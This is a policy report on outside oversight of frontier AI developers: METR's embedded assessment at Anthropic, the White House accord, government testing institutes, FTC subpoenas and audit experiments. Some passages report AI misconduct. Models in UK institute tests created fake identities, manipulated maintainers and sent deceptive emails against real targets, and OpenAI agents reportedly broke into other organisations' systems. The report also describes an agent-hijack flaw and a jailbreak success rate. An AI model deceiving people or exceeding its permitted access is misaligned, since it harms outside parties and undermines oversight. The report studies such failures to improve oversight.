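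### How METR measured the speed-up

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on that assessment from 12 August to 29 October. This comes to about 27 weeks of one person's work, compared with under four for the three investigators' six days at OpenAI. The METR staff held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI.

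The work had begun a month before Amodei's pledge and was more than half finished by the October announcement, so it only partly tests the new terms. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but that the access still exceeded METR's expectations. For this assessment, METR relied on records and on researchers who could explain them, and neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models. It did test an early version of Mythos 5.2 under a separate agreement.

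METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR plotted the scores over time and compared their growth before and after October 2025. It included models that Anthropic had never released, dating each from the day most employees could use it. Outsiders who track only public launches would miss these models, though Anthropic may already be using them to help build the next models.

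| Quantity | METR's estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks in October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |
| Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8, or 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods |
| The same comparison with every developer's models included | 1.4 times | |
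| Share of the acceleration due to AI | About 80% | Substantially uncertain |

The two ranges for the index reflect different kinds of uncertainty. The range from 1.5 to 2.8 is a 95 per cent confidence interval that covers only uncertainty in each model's score. METR got the wider range by changing its assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the data cannot rule out an acceleration of only 10 per cent.

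To explain the lower figure for all developers, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which makes any later rise look steeper. However, the newest unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a single jump.

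Most of the METR team settled on "about twice". They based their judgement on the index and other evidence, some of which Anthropic would not let them publish.

"Twice as fast" describes all of Anthropic's progress, not only the part that AI caused. METR was confident that a faster increase in computing power did not explain the change. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest cause. By October 2026 METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Simple arithmetic converts this guess into a speed-up from AI. If progress used to run at 1 and now runs at 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase. Without that contribution the pace would be 1.2, so AI multiplies it by about 1.7:

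*2 ÷ (2 − 0.8 × 1) ≈ 1.7*

The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the overall pace is 1.3, and about 2.1 if it is 3. These figures exclude whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025, so the full effect is probably somewhat larger.

Anthropic's employees felt a much greater difference. In informal polls on Slack, the company's internal chat, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it need not conflict with the lower figures. A standard formula shows how a large gain on part of a job shrinks across the whole. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor *s*, then

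*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)*

With *s* at 12 and *f* at 0.45, the result is 1.7. A company could be twelve times faster at nearly half its work and still not double its overall pace, because it would spend most of its time on whatever AI had not accelerated, such as waiting for a training run to finish. The 45 per cent is illustrative, but it fits one researcher's account. People used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up. With AI they try far more ideas, but they still have to wait for the results and decide what to try next.

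The news coverage lost some of this precision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with the finding that Anthropic is developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's claim covered only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR does not know how far the gains extend to open-ended research.

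### A low risk and a warning threshold

On the same day, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August edition. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Developers set such thresholds well below the point of serious danger so that they have time to prepare.

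The two judgements are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. METR was also uncertain, but thought that even the later Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

Anthropic said in its public report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) noted at the time that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in this, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement. METR also read the private version, in which, Brinsa recounts, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

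METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than the public wording, "less than two". METR's own estimates were too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, so the public wording was accurate but misleadingly implied that the figure was clearly below two. This is probably the best example so far of what an embedded evaluator can add, because a university group or watchdog with only the public report could not have caught the problem.

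Anthropic published the report in August, but METR's review did not become public until November, nearly three months later, when the company had newer models. If AI shortens the time between model generations, reviews at this pace will increasingly describe models that the developer has already replaced.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both November documents. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR wrote at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss,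 though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they protected.

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because publishing any methods METR had learned for speeding up AI research could accelerate the race that worries both organisations. But these are also the secrets Anthropic would most want to keep from competitors for commercial reasons, and readers cannot tell which motive was behind a particular redaction. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

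METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". They had to rely on it even more because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine that evidence, so another team with the same documents might have reached a different figure.

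Readers can still check some of the work using the published estimates for the index, which show how much the answer changes under different assumptions. Epoch AI, the research group that designed the original index, publishes scores for released models, so anyone can test whether Anthropic's public models have improved faster since October 2025. Outsiders cannot check the unreleased models or most of the evidence that led METR's team to settle on two.

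Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions in METR's report. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

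The refusal weakens Anthropic's case, because showing a secret in confidence to a few officials is much less likely to help a competitor than publishing it. Anthropic already works with the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests its models under confidentiality. The company could let the institute, or a second evaluator, examine METR's evidence and state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

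### Whether Anthropic changed anything

METR's reviews most clearly affect Anthropic's documents. After the May review, METR expected the company to revise its public February report in line with the updated review. That revision would correct the report's argument but might not change how Anthropic trains or releases a model.

The evidence that METR's assessment changed Anthropic's conduct is weaker. On 30 November, in a second part of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The announcement came less than four weeks after METR's assessment, and the delay addresses the same danger. But Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, before METR finished, and he said that no incident had prompted the delay. White likewise attributes the company's voluntary steps to Amodei's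 principles rather than to METR's findings.

METR may have influenced the decision privately. Its staff had talked to Anthropic's researchers for eleven weeks, and by the end both sides held similar views about the acceleration. But the public record contains no case of Anthropic delaying a model against its own wishes on METR's recommendation. The terms do not require Anthropic to respond to a recommendation.

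### Objections to the arrangement

Some critics doubt that access alone proves much. Brookings, a Washington research institute, titled a 2026 publication *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. METR has the expertise, but its November assessment is hard to repeat because another evaluator would need the same records and interviews, as well as Anthropic's permission.

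An evaluator inside a company also depends on what its hosts say. METR has acknowledged that in an earlier review it had to take many of Anthropic's claims on trust, and that its methods would not work against a developer determined to game them. Embedded staff can check more claims because they can search internal systems instead of waiting for prepared documents. But a team equivalent to two and a half people cannot search everything, and Anthropic could decline its requests. METR has defended its work partly by limiting its claims. It has said in the past that it did not claim to audit companies or provide meaningful oversight of them, and that it wanted to help build methods that auditors and governments could use.

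Staffing is easier to fix than trust. Six people can cover more ground than the November team did, and Accenture and SecureBio will add others. But a consulting firm's staff may not be as willing as METR was in May to tell Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate. Anthropic responds that embedded evaluation does not relieve it of responsibility for its models and only makes that responsibility easier to verify.

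As at OpenAI, METR took no payment for the November assessment but accepted free use of the developer's models, mostly for analysing data. Critics can reasonably call this a benefit in kind. It is probably a minor one, since METR's donors have committed enough money that it could buy computing if a company stopped supplying it. (Who should pay auditors is a larger question, which experiments in other industries address better.)

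If METR lost access to Anthropic's records, donors' money could not replace it, so the worry about future access that affected its investigators' judgement at OpenAI applies here too. The May review and the "roughly two" remark suggest that METR's staff have resisted the pressure so far. But neither criticism threatened a product launch, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should withhold a profitable model.

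Publicity gives METR some protection against dismissal. Anthropic announced the arrangement prominently and Amodei made it the first step of his plan, so ending it after a critical report would look like an admission. In the deterrence model from the report's first section, dismissing METR would raise *L*, the loss of reputation and business. That loss deters Anthropic only while customers and competitors care. If other developers dismissed their evaluators, Anthropic could do the same and lose much less, which gives Amodei one reason to want governments to make the practice compulsory.

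### How METR differs from a bank supervisor

Amodei defended embedded evaluators by comparing them to the regulatory "supervisors" who sometimes work alongside bank employees. In the United States, federal agencies such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keep teams of examiners at the largest banks. Embedded evaluators closely resemble these examiners in where they work and what they read, but much less in their power to act on what they find.

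| Power | METR at Anthropic | US federal bank supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| To criticise in public | Yes, within confidentiality terms | Yes, mostly through formal orders |
| To obtain access | By agreement, and Anthropic could decline requests | By law, to all the bank's affairs |
| To publish without a veto | Yes for conclusions, but Anthropic can redact non-public information | The agency decides, but keeps most findings secret |
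| To compel information | No | Yes, including testimony under oath |
| To order a change or a halt | No | Yes, through binding orders |
| To penalise | No | Yes, with fines and bans on individuals |

The public learned more about Anthropic from METR, even after the redactions, than it learns about a large bank from the bank's examiners. American agencies treat examination reports and banks' safety ratings as confidential, and a bank may not normally disclose its own. The usual argument for confidentiality is that banks are franker in private and that a bad rating could start a run on deposits.

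Secrecy does less harm in banking because examiners work for an agency that can act on what they find. An examiner who finds a serious fault can tell the bank to fix it, and the agency can follow with a formal order or a fine. METR can only report a fault to Anthropic and then, within limits, to the public. Its influence therefore depends on readers believing its findings, which is harder when they can't see the evidence.

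The law also protects a bank examiner's position in ways that METR's agreement cannot. A bank has no right to send its examiners away. The Comptroller's office is funded by fees from the banks it supervises, but the law sets those fees and a displeased bank cannot stop paying them, so industry money does not by itself make a supervisor dependent. It is a crime for examiners to accept a gratuity from a bank they have examined.

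Supervisors with legal powers do not always use them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough. In a 2009 review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, found the New York Fed's staff too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Examiners who spend every day with a bank's employees may come to see problems the way those employees do. METR's staff at Anthropic face the same risk, and they also share a profession and many worries with the people they assess.

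Amodei's comparison therefore supports embedding evaluators to learn what is happening inside a company, but not using them as a substitute for a supervisor. Amodei does not appear to disagree, since he has proposed legislation that includes a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. A regulator enforcing such a limit would need people inside the company to measure the speed, and METR's ranges show how hard it would be to prove a violation. An estimate of 1.1 to 2.9 would be weak evidence in court that a developer had broken a limit of two.

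## The White House accord and the government testing institutes

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed a pledge that each company would bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. Its formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the accord applies to today's models.

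Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the accord. Amazon and Microsoft made similar promises to the White House in 2023 but did not sign the accord. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to give evaluators employee-like access. The accord committed the other four signatories to some form of outside checking, on looser terms.

### What the companies promised

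The accord is about a page long. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text, including four "layers" of control that every signatory must put in place.

| Layer | What each company promises |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to keep the models from hacking other systems |
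| Internal checking team | To confirm that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any faults |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent party assess whether the controls work as intended |
| Independent board committee | To have directors receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and make sure the company fixes what they find |

The outside auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are meant to do. Suppose a developer plans to monitor a tenth of its agents' activity for signs of hacking. If the monitor covers that tenth, an auditor could truthfully report that it works as intended, even if agents were breaking into other companies' systems in the unmonitored activity. California's SB 53 has a similar weakness because developers write their own frameworks, but it at least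 makes them publish those frameworks.

Because a company can choose between an auditor and an evaluator, it could commission a set of model tests and never let an outsider examine its records.

Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to do this work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so a firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from strict rules about who may provide it, but her description of the accord is accurate. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds that companies can apparently keep the findings private and that the accord mentions no consequences for breaking it.

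The board committee could be the most useful layer of oversight because directors, unlike outside evaluators, can order managers to act. But its influence depends on who controls the board. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he could replace a director who insisted on delaying a model.

### What the signatories have done since

The accord set no deadlines. The companies agreed to the first ones on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company must form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, still with no penalty for missing the date. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White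 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), gives 31 January as the deadline for minimum standards.

On that schedule, a company could hire its auditor a month before the signatories agree on what counts as good controls. The first contracts may therefore have to define the standard, and the company being audited will be negotiating them.

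Anthropic and OpenAI had outside evaluators before the deadline was set, so the deadline probably matters more for the other four companies. METR's evaluators were already working inside Anthropic, but their November assessment measured the speed of AI research, which would not by itself meet the promise to have controls checked. OpenAI's pilot with four organisations is closer to the accord's terms because it covers safeguards and monitoring systems as well as models. OpenAI also has protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods, neither of which the accord requires.

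OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that the company did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge of 12 September. Any common minimum carries the risk that a company that has promised more will retreat to it and still say it keeps its word.

### The case for self-policing

In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. His administration mainly argues that heavier rules would cause the United States to lose its lead over China. In May he refused to sign an earlier order on AI because he did not want to get in the way of that lead. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also objects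 to the cost of complying with different state laws.

Self-policing also has the advantage of speed. The companies agreed to have auditors within about three months of signing, while EY judged in its June *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) that Congress was unlikely to pass sweeping AI regulation that year. The accord brought together executives who disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is. It also acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to write its measures into law. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

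Some signatories were more cautious. Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and Zuckerberg used the same word (The Hitavada, 2026, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*).

Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves developers free to set the scope and scale of their own oversight. He had made the general point that "Power does not regulate itself" in *The empty national AI policy framework*, which addressed an earlier Trump policy.

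OpenAI's recent history supports the critics. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before its agents started breaking into other organisations' computers. Two of the accord's layers, internal controls and an internal team, are of limited use if managers ignore them. An outside auditor who reports only to the board helps if the directors are willing to act, but otherwise customers and legislators may never learn what the auditor found. In the deterrence model described earlier, the developer's expected loss then stays at $2 million, the same as for a company that no outsider checks, because there is no legal penalty and the chance of public exposure has not changed.

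The administration's argument about speed is a fair defence of starting with a voluntary agreement, but it does not explain the lack of a publication rule, which would have taken only one more sentence. Three of the signatories had been considering something more demanding. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea and wanted the body to resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that can fine and expel American stockbrokers.

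### How companies kept their 2023 promises

AI companies had made promises at the White House before. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. They promised to:

- test models before release, including with outside experts
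- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect the weights of unreleased models
- make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated content
- publish their models' abilities and limitations
- research AI's risks to society
- develop AI that helps with major social problems

Advocacy groups doubted from the start that the accord would be enough. Common Dreams reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, welcomed the Biden administration's efforts but wanted more than voluntary commitments from large technology companies.

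In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments. They broke the commitments down into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over 50 per cent. The seven original signatories generally did better than those that joined later.

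The lowest scores were for protecting model weights. The average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. The other five must therefore have averaged about 54 per cent:

*(0.17 × 16) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.54*

So even the companies that published something on the subject showed, on average, only about half of what the researchers looked for.

Like the public scorecards, the study measured what companies disclosed rather than what they did. A company might guard its weights well without saying how, because the details would help thieves, so actual compliance was probably higher than the scores suggest. The pledges were also vague, so the researchers had to decide what counted as keeping them, and a more lenient reading of "invest in cybersecurity" could have produced a different ranking.

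The study also cannot show how much the pledges changed companies' behavior. OpenAI was already testing its models with outside experts before July 2023, so a high score may partly reflect practices a company would have followed anyway. A better test would compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign, but nearly every large American developer signed.

Even so, the results give little reason to rely on promises that nobody enforces. A company could earn points in this study by publishing evidence, which is far easier than delaying a model, yet the average company missed nearly half of the points. The 2026 accord lacks the 2023 pledge's promise to report publicly on models, so researchers who try to grade its signatories may have even less evidence to use.

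### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more precise promises to the British and South Korean governments, and four others joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the level at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risks below that level. If it could not, it would not develop or deploy the model.

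The fixed deadline seems to have helped get frameworks published. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published their first frameworks, or a draft in xAI's case, in the weeks around the Paris summit. By the spring of 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had one. SaferAI graded these frameworks, and none scored well.

The companies have been less faithful to the promise to stop. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all retreated from their pledges to pause. Nobody has the job of deciding whether this breaks the Seoul commitments, and the answer is debatable because each company sets its own thresholds and may revise them.

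Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report on it only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments on transparency. Google replied that it was fulfilling them. The commitments did not provide for anyone to rule on the dispute or penalize a breach.

This record gives some reason to expect that the accord's signatories will hire auditors by 31 December or soon afterwards, because a missed deadline is easy for anyone to see, but much less reason to expect that the auditors will be demanding.

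### The UK AI Security Institute

Governments can also test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, is probably the best-resourced public body doing so. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, many recruited from AI companies and leading universities. It can test for dangerous abilities that a university might not be able to study safely or legally.

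The institute is publicly funded, so it doesn't need to please paying clients, but it still depends on developers for access to unreleased models. The British government's memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI are explicitly voluntary and not legally binding. A developer can refuse to provide a model, provide it late or limit the tests. In April 2024, six months after leading companies agreed to government testing during a summit at Bletchley Park, Politico reported that several of them, including OpenAI and Meta, had not yet given the institute access to models before release. Access has improved since then, though tests can still be rushed, as they were for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

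The institute publishes some of its findings and withholds details that could help people misuse a model. It has said it is not a regulator and does not certify any system as safe. If its testers found an unreleased model very dangerous, they could warn the developer and British ministers but could not stop the release.

The institute has been willing to publish awkward results. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes one case from July 2026, when two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, manipulated the people who maintain real projects, and sent deceptive emails. The institute said the actions came from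 a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents.

This embarrassed the institute as well as the developers. Its testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards, and they did not fully understand why the models attacked real targets. They are now building network controls and real-time monitoring to catch such behaviour sooner. Even a well-funded public tester can evidently make some of the same mistakes as the companies it tests. Any law that gave such a body more access to dangerous models would also need to fund secure facilities to run them.

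### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI, the American counterpart, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in 2024, roughly an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, and it had at most a few dozen staff in its early years.

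OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. EY reports that CAISI announced further voluntary agreements with several leading developers in May 2026. Like the British institute, CAISI has no power to demand access to a model or delay its launch.

Developers sometimes act quickly on what CAISI finds. In 2025 its testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. A skilled intruder could have combined them with another attack to take over the agent's session and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI said the attack worked about half the time and that it fixed the flaws within one business day. The company had good reason to act quickly, since a fix cost little and customers would have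 blamed it for a break-in.

CAISI's most critical public report, published in September 2025, evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with which it had no such relationship. Using a common jailbreaking technique, its testers got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. DeepSeek had published its weights, so CAISI needed no permission to test the models or report the results. The US government also had a political interest in showing that Chinese models were worse. That does not make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to want equally detailed public reports on American models.

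Although a developer cannot dismiss CAISI as it could an embedded evaluator, a president can change the institute's purpose. In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped "Safety" from its name and told it to concentrate on national security risks, foreign AI and American competitiveness.

Government testers have some advantages that private money cannot buy. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, secure computing facilities, and expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An evaluator such as METR cannot easily judge whether a model's advice on a weapon goes beyond what hostile states already know, because that information is secret.

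### The 30-day review

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 brought national security agencies into this testing. A developer may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before release; an earlier draft would have allowed 90. The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, leads the process of deciding which models are covered. The order explicitly creates no licensing or mandatory approval requirement.

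Officials can use the time to prepare their own defences or to raise concerns with the developer in confidence. A developer that disagrees with them can still release the model. In *Trump killed his own AI order*, O'Brien (2026) quotes the White House as denying that it was overseeing all new models and saying that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

The administration presented the detailed framework to companies at a meeting on 4 August but did not plan to publish it. Nolan pieced together some of its contents from press reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, though officials had not clearly defined either condition. It appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese models that most worry US officials. Several officials from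 different parts of the administration would run each review, and companies were to submit models close to their final form.

Under one reported provision, the model would sit in a high-security environment during the review, with all access logged and employees' use limited. Nolan suggests that this may apply to the developer's own staff. If so, it would be a rare and potentially important check on internal use, which release rules usually don't cover. But a company could avoid the restriction by not submitting the model, or could use the model internally for months before the review began.

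Both sides of the debate over AI regulation criticised the secrecy. Nolan quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, feared that officials were building a licensing system in secret. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wanted a civilian agency to do the work so the public could question it.

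A review can also be less voluntary in practice than on paper. EY notes that the government, which buys AI, could use its purchasing rules to impose conditions on developers without a new law. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried that the NSA director's broad discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic, then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Such informal pressure may get a developer to cooperate where a nonprofit could not. It also falls most heavily on whichever company is out of favour, even though that company's models may not be the most dangerous.

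### The FTC's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, can compel companies to provide information. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the commission had confirmed that it subpoenaed both companies over possible violations. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

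| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | About £66 million (2025) | Up to $10 million (2024) | About $425 million (2024), for all its work |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A few dozen in its early years | More than 1,000, many of them lawyers |
| Access | Models, by voluntary agreement | Models, by voluntary agreement | Documents and testimony, by legal demand |
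| What it can publish | Findings, without sensitive details | Findings, without sensitive details | Its complaints and orders, but it must generally keep subpoenaed material confidential |
| Can a developer refuse? | Yes | Yes | Only by persuading the FTC or a court to limit the demand |
| Penalties | None | None | Mostly for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule |

The FTC can therefore learn things that Anthropic and OpenAI would not tell an evaluator, but it can act on them only if they show "unfair or deceptive" practices under the law. Deception is easier to show than unfairness. For example, the FTC can act if a company tells customers that it tests dangerous models in a sealed environment when it knows it does not.

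Consumer protection law could give the accord some legal force that its text lacks. A company that fails to hire an auditor by 31 December breaks a promise to the White House, but if it advertises an independent audit that never took place, it may also have deceived its customers. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. However, the accord does not require companies to say anything about their audits, and a company can protect itself by saying very little.

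Unfairness is harder to prove. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify if it harmed the platform's users. The test is a poor fit for a catastrophe that has not happened, because a disaster with a 1 per cent chance of resulting from a developer's carelessness is not "likely" in the ordinary sense of the word, however enormous it would be.

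The FTC faced this problem in 2016, when it ruled against LabMD, a medical laboratory with lax data security. It reasoned that a practice can be unfair if the possible injury is large, even when its probability is low. A federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order two years later. The court left the question of probability open, but held that the FTC could not order a company to have a reasonable security programme without specifying what it had to do or stop doing. An order to test AI models safely could fail for the same reason. The FTC would need to spell out what safe testing involves, which takes the technical expertise that CAISI and the British institute have.

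An FTC order can require outside assessments, but these also have weaknesses. After a privacy case, Facebook agreed in 2012 to have an independent firm assess its privacy controls every two years. The accounting firm PwC found the controls effective for the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned during that period that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on millions of its users. Facebook paid PwC, and the assessment relied heavily on controls that Facebook had designed, much as the accord's auditors will check whether a developer's own controls work as intended. Unlike the accord, the FTC could seek penalties, and in 2019 it secured $5 billion from Facebook for violating the 2012 order.

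## Pollution audits in Gujarat and hiring-software audits in New York City

Facebook hired and paid the firm that found its privacy controls effective, and under the White House accord each developer will hire its own auditor. Economists measured how this arrangement affects audits in an experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, comparing auditors the plants had chosen with auditors the researchers had assigned. The evidence from New York City is less controlled. The city made bias audits of hiring software compulsory in 2023, but employers choose the auditors and largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

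### Gujarat's old system

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits. To comply, the plants later studied in an experiment had to hire a private audit firm. The firm's staff had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and report to both the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

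The court foresaw the conflict of interest and set rules against it. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the Board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these rules had not worked. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The Board thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave them only a cursory review. Industry had gone to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the Board never followed up on them.

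To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent engineers to remeasure pollution at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for particles in smoke, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the engineers found 19 per cent in that range. The auditors seem to have picked numbers low enough to pass and high enough to look plausible. Across all pollutants, they wrongly reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limits.

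### What the experiment changed

The researchers and the Board took all 473 plants that had to submit audits in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half to new terms for two years.

| | Old terms (240 plants) | New terms (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
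| Who rechecked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, for a random 20 per cent |
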